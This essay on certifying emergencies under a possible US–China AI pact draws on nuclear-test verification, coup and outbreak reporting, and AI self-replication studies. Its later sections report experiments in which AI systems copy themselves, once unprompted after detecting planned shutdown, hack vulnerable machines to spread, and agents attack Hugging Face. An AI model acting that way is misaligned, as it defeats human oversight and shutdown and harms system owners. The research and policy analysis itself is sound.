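The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network and a data centre that locates events and screens out those that look natural. But the treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. Even if a government asks the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, their analysis officially counts as that government's own.

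This arrangement protects the data centre, because governments have less reason to attack its data if it never accuses anyone. But two governments can also look at the same data and announce opposite conclusions, as the United States and China did in early 2026.

On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion, which is done by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

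The organisation replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). It added that the network can detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). But a small or muffled explosion could have fallen below the 500-tonne limit, so the finding did not show that the accusation was groundless.

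On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the signal had a magnitude of 2.75 and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

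The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation changed its account. Perhaps the first statement meant only that no signal was strong enough to identify as a test, but Li Song took it as clearing China, and many other readers would have too. The second statement could also be read in China's favour. It meant that nobody could tell whether there had been a test, but Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, headlined its report *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026), which means that the organisation had not confirmed a Chinese test.

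NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found that the signal had features of an explosion, but it had good data from only one station, where a natural earthquake can look similar. It put the apparent size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi. Liang cites an American scientific report that found that muffling in rock can shrink a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. With that much muffling, a 300-tonne test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. The signal therefore fits both the American accusation and a small earthquake.

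CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite pictures neither supported nor disproved the US allegation that China had conducted a nuclear test there. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation by 17 February. On 23 February Yeaw, a US official, presented what he called new, declassified details, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Such releases can help, but outsiders still have to trust the government that chose what to declassify.

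Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the United States could have demanded that China explain itself within 48 hours, or it could have requested an inspection. An Executive Council of 51 states would then have had 96 hours to decide on the inspection, with at least 30 votes needed for approval. The accuser and the accused may argue their case but not vote. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, and none may come from either country.

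Even this procedure might not have settled the 2020 case. The organisation published two locations about 59 kilometres apart, but an inspection area may not stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The United States would have had to choose one location, and finding nothing there would not have ruled out the other.

Nobody can use the procedure, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Either country can prevent all inspections by not ratifying, even though neither could veto an inspection if the treaty were in force.

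Later in 2026 the United States and China discussed how to get better evidence. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the United States had begun to stress new verification measures and that experts had suggested seismic or radiation detectors at test sites. If all five official nuclear powers adopted the measures, China would not be singled out. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that Chinese officials had first raised the idea of such visits, though the talks were informal and preliminary.

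An AI inspectorate could avoid some of the confusion of February 2026 by publishing in advance the smallest event it can detect, and by choosing among three verdicts: the event happened, it did not happen, or the evidence is inconclusive. The pact would also need to specify what the parties must do after an inconclusive verdict, since such verdicts will be common.

### What the voting rule does to the verdict

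If several certifiers vote, the number of votes required matters as much as who they are. Suppose a panel has five independent members, each of whom judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. When an event is real, the chance that at least three confirm it is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The chance that all five members confirm a real event is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. When no event has occurred, each member has a 10 per cent chance of confirming one. The table shows how often each rule gives the right or wrong result, and what happens if a government controls two members' votes.

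| Votes needed | Real event confirmed, all honest | False event confirmed, all honest | Real event confirmed, two always vote no | False event confirmed, two always vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Three of five, with at least one from each bloc | 97.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.05% | 0% | 2.8% |
| All five | 59.0% | 0.001% | 0% | 0.1% |

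Of the rules compared here, only a simple majority can still confirm a real event after an accused government has captured two members. All three honest members must then vote yes, which happens 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time. But if the accuser has captured the two, a mistake by any honest member is enough to certify an event that never happened, which occurs 27 per cent of the time.

In the second row, each bloc has a veto. Each appoints two of the five members, the fifth is neutral, and certification needs a yes vote from at least one member from each bloc. With honest members, this has very little downside. If an accuser has captured its own two members, the veto lowers the risk of false certification only from 27 to 19 per cent. Its main benefit is that at least one appointee of the accused bloc must support every confirmed event, so the bloc can't easily call the panel partisan.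 The drawback is that an accused bloc can block any finding if both of its appointees always vote no.

A larger body is harder to capture. If the accuser and accused both sit on the test ban treaty's Executive Council, 20 of the other 49 members would have to withhold their votes to block an inspection. But the members are governments, and allies tend to vote together, so those 49 votes may represent far fewer independent opinions.

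The voting rule also affects how strongly a "no" counts as evidence against an emergency. Suppose an honest panel, judging from separate evidence, meets only after two independent detectors have sounded the alarm, which in the earlier example meant a 91 per cent chance that the emergency was real. Under majority rule, a "yes" raises that chance to 99.9 per cent and a "no" lowers it to about 8 per cent. If the pact requires unanimity, a failure to confirm still leaves the chance at about 80 per cent, because honest panels would miss 41 per cent of real events. An accused government would claim that the panel had cleared it, as China did with the CTBTO's first statement. A pact that requires unanimity should therefore allow milder measures, such as an inspection, when most of the panel votes yes.

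### Who could certify AI events in late 2026

No existing body has a mandate to certify an AI emergency for both the United States and China. The table compares the closest candidates. Its last two columns are estimates based mainly on each government's behavior so far.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Funding | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Test models and advise their own governments | Mostly by agreement with developers | Their governments | Would accept its own | Would reject an American verdict |
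| International network of institutes | Compare testing methods | Through its members | Member governments | Is a member | Is not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise research for governments | Mainly published research | UN bodies support it | Opposed | Likely to accept its advice |
| Independent evaluators | Test models and investigate incidents | Whatever developers allow | Donors or clients | Possible | Doubtful |
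| Embedded evaluators | Examine a company's work from inside | Potentially the deepest | Depends on the arrangement | Possible | Doubtful |
| Auditors under state laws or the White House accord | Check a company's safety controls | Company records | Usually the audited company | More likely under the accord | Very unlikely |

The national institutes have some of the best testers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release. But the American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. In 2025 it published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Even if that evaluation was fair, Beijing would hardly let the same office decide whether a Chinese developer had met a trigger. Washington would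 have similar doubts about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese research institutions.

The UN panel looks more neutral. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarize the science each year. However, its remit excludes military AI, and it has no power to inspect companies. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing its members in February 2026.

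Independent evaluators can work much faster than a UN panel. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has already investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still depends on them for access, which a developer that expects a bad verdict can refuse.

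Embedded evaluators could partly solve this, because they would already be inside the company when something went wrong. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. To certify a trigger, such evaluators would need the right to report directly to the other parties without the company's permission. They would also need protection from dismissal, since a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. China would want a say in choosing them, just as the United States would if Chinese developers hosted evaluators.

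Auditors have a narrower job. They can check whether a company follows its safety framework, but a company could follow it perfectly and still suffer a theft of model weights. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish these frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publishing and reporting requirements. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, so it might not accept an auditor whose authority comes from one. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

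Individual scientists from rival countries find it easier to work together than their governments do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Shanghai AI Lab, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British, Korean and Japanese institutes, though nobody from the American centre. The contributors took part as individuals and agreed on research topics, which is much easier than agreeing that one side's company has caused an emergency. But a pact could draw its technical panel from a group like this and leave the final judgment to governments, as the test ban does.

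Such a panel would often lack the evidence to decide, so the parties need to settle who bears the burden of proof. The civil society article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* places this burden on developers, who would have to show regulators in advance that their systems will not cross a red line. This removes a developer's incentive to hide evidence. But the article concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove this, so a trigger based on failure to prove safety would fire for almost every leading model at once. A narrower rule would leave the burden on the accuser unless the accused did not give the certifier agreed records by a fixed deadline. The certifier would then only have to confirm that the records had not arrived.

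## How a severe mandated response invites dispute

A developer that faces a year-long halt for missing a records deadline would look for an excuse, such as a network failure on the day. If it faced only a warning letter, it probably wouldn't bother. Whether a party disputes a trigger therefore depends on the mandated response as well as on the evidence. The argument has four premises:

1. A party can accept a finding or dispute it, and it chooses whichever it expects to cost less.
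2. If it accepts, the response goes ahead and costs it C.
3. If it disputes, it pays d in lost credibility, legal fees or strained relations, whether or not the dispute succeeds.
4. The dispute blocks the response with probability p. If it fails, the party pays C as well.

Accepting costs C, and disputing costs d + (1 − p)C on average, so disputing is cheaper when

pC > d.

Suppose a dispute has a probability p = 0.2 of blocking the response, and disputing brings a loss d = 10 whether or not it succeeds. If the response would bring the party a loss C = 20, the expected loss from disputing is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, so the party accepts the response. If C is 100, the expected loss from disputing is 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, so the party disputes. The expected losses from accepting and disputing are equal when C = d/p, which here is 50.

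Whether the event really happened affects the formula only through p and d, since strong evidence makes a false denial less likely to work and more embarrassing. If better evidence lowers p to 0.05, the party will accept a response that causes it a loss of up to 200. If poor evidence raises p to 0.5, it will dispute any response that causes a loss above 20. A pact can therefore attach harsher responses to events that its members can prove more convincingly.

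The example also treats p as fixed, but p probably rises with C. A harsh response often also hurts the states that have to carry it out, so they may welcome an excuse not to. The same incentive can lead a party to hide an event, or a certifier to avoid making a finding.

### The coup that Washington did not name

US law bars many kinds of aid to a government after its military deposes a duly elected leader. The provision dates from the 1980s and is now Section 7008 of the yearly foreign aid legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). Section 7008 sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place.

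On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, and suspended the constitution. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. The US administration never formally determined whether the removal was a coup. That July, Jen Psaki, the State Department's spokeswoman, told reporters that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest, according to a transcript published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

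Here the certifier wanted to avoid the response, because cutting aid would have reduced Washington's influence in Cairo. It had no deadline, so it could block the response by saying nothing, which put p close to 1. The main consequence was criticism. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accused the administration of ignoring the law and argued that it should have asked Congress for a waiver.

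The Congressional Research Service lists six other cases in which the government did not invoke the provision. In 2009 the State Department called the removal of Honduras's president a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup". In 2010 it suggested that Niger's ousted president no longer counted as duly elected, because he had extended his own rule. Officials suspended aid in both cases, but they avoided a finding that would have barred them from restoring it until an elected government took office. So the severity of a response depends on how hard it is to end as well as on how much it takes away.

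Officials sometimes make a finding even when it has serious consequences. When soldiers seized power in Niger again in July 2023, the United States had a costly air base there. US officials avoided the word "coup" mostly because of the aid law, according to Lawfare, but they made the formal finding in October. In some of the other cases, the facts were unclear. In Algeria in 2019, for example, the president resigned after the army chief called for his impeachment. Egypt supports the argument better because the facts fitted the law closely and Psaki openly gave the national interest as a reason for not deciding.

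In the 2023 budget year, Congress added a waiver that lets the government find that a coup has occurred and still continue a particular programme. The State Department first used it in 2024 to keep maritime security aid going to Gabon after a coup there. But the government had made findings about Mali, Burma, Guinea and Burkina Faso before the waiver existed, so it is too early to say that the waiver makes findings more likely.

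### Outbreaks that governments report late

Governments that report a disease outbreak risk losing trade and tourism. About a quarter of states imposed trade or travel restrictions during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, although WHO considers that these add little protection. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* notes that governments that did not report outbreaks cited the losses of those that had.

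A country can take weeks to report an outbreak because it lacks good laboratories or because its health minister is reluctant, so late reports are hard to interpret. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness delayed reports, in addition to any lack of capacity.

Meningitis in Africa allows a closer test because the incentives for reporting it changed twice. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims, many of whom could not afford the vaccine. From 1996, an international group offered subsidised vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

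*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about 6 points a year once reports could bring vaccines. Measles reports showed no significant change in either period. Using measles as a comparison weakened the evidence for the fall, but the evidence for the rise held up.

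Reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. A sudden report of no cases might have been believable from a country outside the belt, but not from one inside it. The formula predicts this pattern, since p was higher outside the belt. But WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, and according to the study, data of this kind cannot prove causation.

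South Africa took the opposite course in November 2021, when it promptly told WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. South Africa may have reported the variant because it thought that was right, and hiding it would probably have failed anyway, since scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found it. But its experience gives the next government a reason to expect a high C.

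One remedy is to make concealment less likely to succeed, as the 2005 reform did by letting WHO share outbreak news without the affected government's consent. The working paper *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2023) found that the reform increased reporting by states with weak ties to the United States and its allies. In Ge's model, these states had the most reason to hide outbreaks because they expected more restrictions and less help. The paper measures cooperation by counting the outbreak notices WHO published, which may also reflect which outbreaks WHO chose to publicise.

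### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

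Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company alone.

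Williams and Freund give another justification for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and it closely matches the formula. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution, without first settling whether they were required, and later described their cost as reasonable. But it abandoned the much more costly response before it had to decide whether the trigger had been met.

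But the collective action explanation fits these facts too, since a company also loses little ground to competitors by keeping a safeguard that is easy to keep. The old policy had an "escape clause" that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, so competition alone did not force it to drop the pledge. Williams and Freund think relying on the clause would have been worse, because it would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. The case is therefore consistent with the dispute argument but does not show that the pledge's burden was the main reason Anthropic dropped it.

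A company can also rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, which makes p almost 1. Its only reason to keep a pledge is then d, which is mainly the trust it would lose by backing out. Some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the change. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest on its scale, and two days later it began releasing the model. To reduce the risk, it limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had to restrict some features but could still sell the model, which fits the idea that companies declare thresholds more readily when the response is bearable.

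Other explanations are plausible. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so few people would have believed a claim that its newest model posed little cyber risk. A "Critical" rating also advertises how capable a model is. OpenAI might therefore have declared the level even if the required response had been harsher.

### Making a finding easier to accept

The parties could grade the response, starting with mild measures and requiring better evidence for harsher ones. Several published plans for AI emergencies use response levels, and Anthropic has set a goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder" for governments. In the table's invented example, the accused developer always loses 10 from a dispute.

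| Evidence | Response | Cost to developer (C) | Chance a dispute works (p) | pC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector sounds an alarm | Preserve records and admit inspectors | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two independent detectors agree | Pause the training run for three days | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A panel confirms the event | Halt the run for 30 days | 100 | 0.08 | 8 |

No step is worth disputing by itself, because pC never reaches 10. But a developer that knows it has broken the pact will also consider the later steps. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the inspectors will find enough to trigger the 30-day halt. Ignoring the three-day pause, admitting them has an expected loss of 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25. At p = 0.5, disputing is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds 20, so the developer disputes the first step.

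A developer with nothing to hide has much less reason to refuse a low-burden inspection, so refusal is some evidence of guilt. But a developer might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. The pact could allow for this by letting the developer choose among several approved inspectors, and by making refusal of all of them itself a trigger.

A first step should also be easy to undo. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so a three-day pause leaves chips idle and delays the run but destroys no work. If the pause doesn't end automatically, as a circuit-breaker halt does, the developer will treat it as the start of an indefinite halt. American officials had a similar worry about aid cuts that they could not easily reverse.

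Compensation can also discourage disputes, but the amount needed depends on its terms. In the earlier example, where the response costs 100, p is 0.2 and d is 10, a payment of 10 is enough to make disputing unprofitable if only a party that accepts the finding receives it. If the party is paid whenever the response goes ahead, even after a failed dispute, the payment must be 50. The first version is much cheaper, but it also penalises a party that honestly believes the finding is wrong.

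The meningitis vaccines were compensation in kind, and they also helped contain the outbreak. An AI pact could offer emergency security help to a company that reports a theft. Compensation should stay below the party's loss, or someone may manufacture an event to collect it, as Blackstone tried to do with Hovnanian's default.

The parties could also have one body make the finding and another choose the response. In the Egyptian case, an independent panel could have found that there had been a coup while the president decided what to do about the aid. The Congressional Research Service raises a deadline for determinations and a role for independent third parties as options for Congress. If the law had set a deadline, failing to make a determination by then would have visibly broken it.

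WHO's experience suggests that separating the finding from the response has limits, because other governments can react to its findings however they like. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) links the regulations' failure to achieve their goals during COVID-19 to unintended effects of the information WHO provided. Other governments imposed travel bans on South Africa that no WHO rule required. So the separation lowers C only if the other parties also promise not to add their own penalties.

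### When the response is too mild

A response that nobody bothers to dispute may do little good. Williams and Freund make this point about the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes on its models. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies releasing the model would not provoke the same reaction as a pause, which would signal that the company takes the danger seriously.

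A severe response can also be worth mandating even if it is disputed. Suppose a 30-day halt would prevent 90 per cent of the expected harm, while a mild response would prevent 30 per cent. If the accused party disputes the halt and the probability p that the dispute blocks it is 0.2, the halt prevents 72 per cent of the harm on average. The mild response does better only if p is above two-thirds. Drafters who soften every response until nobody objects could therefore make the pact much less useful.

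If the dispute delays the halt until it can prevent only 30 per cent of the harm, the average falls to 24 per cent, which is less than the mild response would have achieved. Concealment is worse, because other parties cannot respond to an event they don't know about.

The parties can often avoid this choice by taking a mild step at once and arguing about the severe one while the mild step is in force. The mild step has to slow the harm for as long as the argument lasts. For example, cutting an AI system's outside connections might stop it from copying itself to new servers, if no copies had already escaped, but preserving records would not.

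## Verified autonomous replication as a trigger

Cutting an AI system's outside connections achieves little once a copy is running somewhere else, so many people want a trigger that fires when a system replicates. But they use the word for three different events:

- *Instructed copying.* In a test, researchers tell a model to copy itself onto machines they control, and it succeeds.
- *Unprompted copying.* In a test, researchers give a model some other task, and it copies itself anyway.
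- *Escape.* A copy runs on outside machines without authorisation.

| Event | Evidence that would prove it | Likely denial | Response it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed copying | Full logs, and a second laboratory's repeat of the test | "A person ordered it" | Tighter security around the model |
| Unprompted copying | The complete instructions, every failed trial, and a repeat without hints | "The test pushed it into copying" | Disclosure and outside testing |
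| Escape | Records from the host machine and its network, matching weights, and no record of approval | "A person put it there" | An urgent joint effort to find and stop the copies |

Instructed copying is the easiest to verify, at least for open-weight models, because a rival who doubts the result can download the weights and rerun the test. But it only shows that a model is able to copy itself, and so many models can now do this in some form that a severe response would affect dozens of them at once.

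Copying is more worrying when it is unprompted, but "unprompted" is a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that an agent has deployed. An agent that is supposed to keep a service available might copy itself as a sensible way to do that. Two honest laboratories could observe the same test and disagree about whether the copying was prompted.

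Of the three, only escape is already an emergency. It is the best candidate for a trigger with a demanding response, but it is also the hardest to prove.

### What the red lines leave open

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists, including some from China and the United States. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, states that an AI system must never be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

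The word "and" is ambiguous. If a person approves the copying but gives no help, the system has crossed the line if both approval and assistance are required, but not if the line forbids only copying that lacks both. "Able" is also a problem, because a system could cross the line without ever making a copy. The obvious way to test this ability is to order the system to copy itself, but the order is itself a form of approval. The statement also doesn't specify who may approve a copy, where the copy must run or for how long. IDAIS did call for methods to make its red lines testable, and it wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would not cross them.

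The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have backed since September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The call names no specific line, but its organisers' FAQ gives examples, including a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers do not endorse any particular example and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

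Dropping "assistance" removes the ambiguity about "and". But the wording still doesn't define how often a system must succeed to be "capable", or whether a researcher's instruction counts as authorisation. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* avoids the question of capability by banning the act. It says AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", but "autonomously" is no easier to define.

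### The Fudan dispute

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already replicate itself. They tested two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each, versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same device, and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end and could keep running without the original.

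Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10. Neither model refused. In three failed trials, Llama did not work out how to replicate, for example because it did not account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed trial, the AI system shut down the program running its own model.

The researchers also tried two more alarming scenarios, and both produced successes. In one, they told the system to copy itself and have the copy make another. In the other, the system copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers, playing a "bad actor", had added code that ordered it to.

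The Fudan team concluded that these models had "surpassed" the red line, although OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for stronger models. The team had a reasonable argument from the companies' own wording, since OpenAI's safety framework had listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk and a one-sentence order is close to the minimum.

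Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The paper also describes cases in which a system working on an unrelated task detected that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

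Other researchers have given several reasons for not treating the line as crossed. Most of their criticism is about the follow-up or about replication tests in general, but it applies at least as strongly to the original experiment:

- *The systems did not have to break in.* Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that the Fudan agents already had access to the target machine.
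- *They did not have to survive.* Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that the follow-up did not show sustained replication past realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection.
- *Success in a laboratory doesn't carry over.* According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, which is beyond current systems.

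The Fudan researchers partly conceded the point about resources. They did not test whether an AI system could earn money and rent its own chips, and left that to future work.

Uuk and colleagues had three reviewers rate the quality of 19 studies on loss of control. They rated the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously, and a British study as weak evidence that they can't. Their overall verdict was "Speculative", which in their scheme meant the evidence conflicted, not that replication was unlikely.

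None of these critics denies that the copies ran, but they argue that the red line was not meant to cover an AI copying itself on request, on a machine it had been given. I think most neutral observers would agree with them, but the Beijing wording doesn't settle the question. People had approved the copying but had not assisted it, and the statement is ambiguous about that case. A pact with that wording would have led to a plausible dispute in its first year, even with the full logs available.

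### RepliBench and the tests since

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead splits replication into 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to buy compute from a cloud provider.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks in RepliBench. But a task counts as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance, a model that scores 50 per cent this way succeeds on a single attempt only about 7 per cent of the time. A trigger based on RepliBench would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

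Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed.

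Rivals could use the same scores to argue that a model is close to replicating or far from it. If a model has a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it completes all four 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to 50 per cent. Outside a laboratory, a failed attempt might alert someone or might go unnoticed, so rivals could disagree about whether the model would get a second attempt.

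In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole replication sequence by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
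| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

With a threshold of 20 per cent, GPT-5.4 would meet the trigger if the certifier ignored refusals, but not if it counted them as failures. Ignoring refusals makes sense for measuring ability, since someone may find a way to stop a model refusing, while counting them makes sense for predicting what the model will do as released.

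The Claude and GPT models also did not copy themselves. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent is alarming as a measure of hacking skill, but it doesn't measure self-replication in the ordinary sense.

The Qwen models copied themselves. In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human input. They had given each machine one easily exploited weakness and no defences. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about AI systems spreading on their own.

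The newest results come from Anthropic, which studied whether models could spread through household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

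No escape had been publicly confirmed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI's agents reached outside machines in the Hugging Face break-in that July, but breaking into a machine is not the same as leaving a running copy there. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, points out that a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer traces, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modest reassurance.

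As these abilities grew, the companies tied fewer requirements to them. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first scaling policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version reduced replication to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have had good technical reasons, but a rival could reasonably conclude that they had moved the threshold as their models approached it.

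### An illustrative clause

A pact could avoid much of the Fudan dispute by making escape the trigger and excluding tests. The numbers in this draft are only examples.

> A replication event has occurred if the certifier finds that (1) an AI system started a copy of itself on a computer, and no person chose that computer or started the copy; (2) the copy has its own model weights, which are the same as the original's or derived from them; (3) no identified person with the right to use that computer had approved running the copy there; and (4) one such copy ran for 24 hours, or three ran at the same time on computers with different owners. Telling the original system to copy itself does not count as choosing the computer or starting the copy.

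The Fudan and Palisade experiments would not meet this definition, because the researchers had the right to use the machines and had approved the copying. An AI system that rented a server under a false name would meet the third condition, since no identified person had approved anything.

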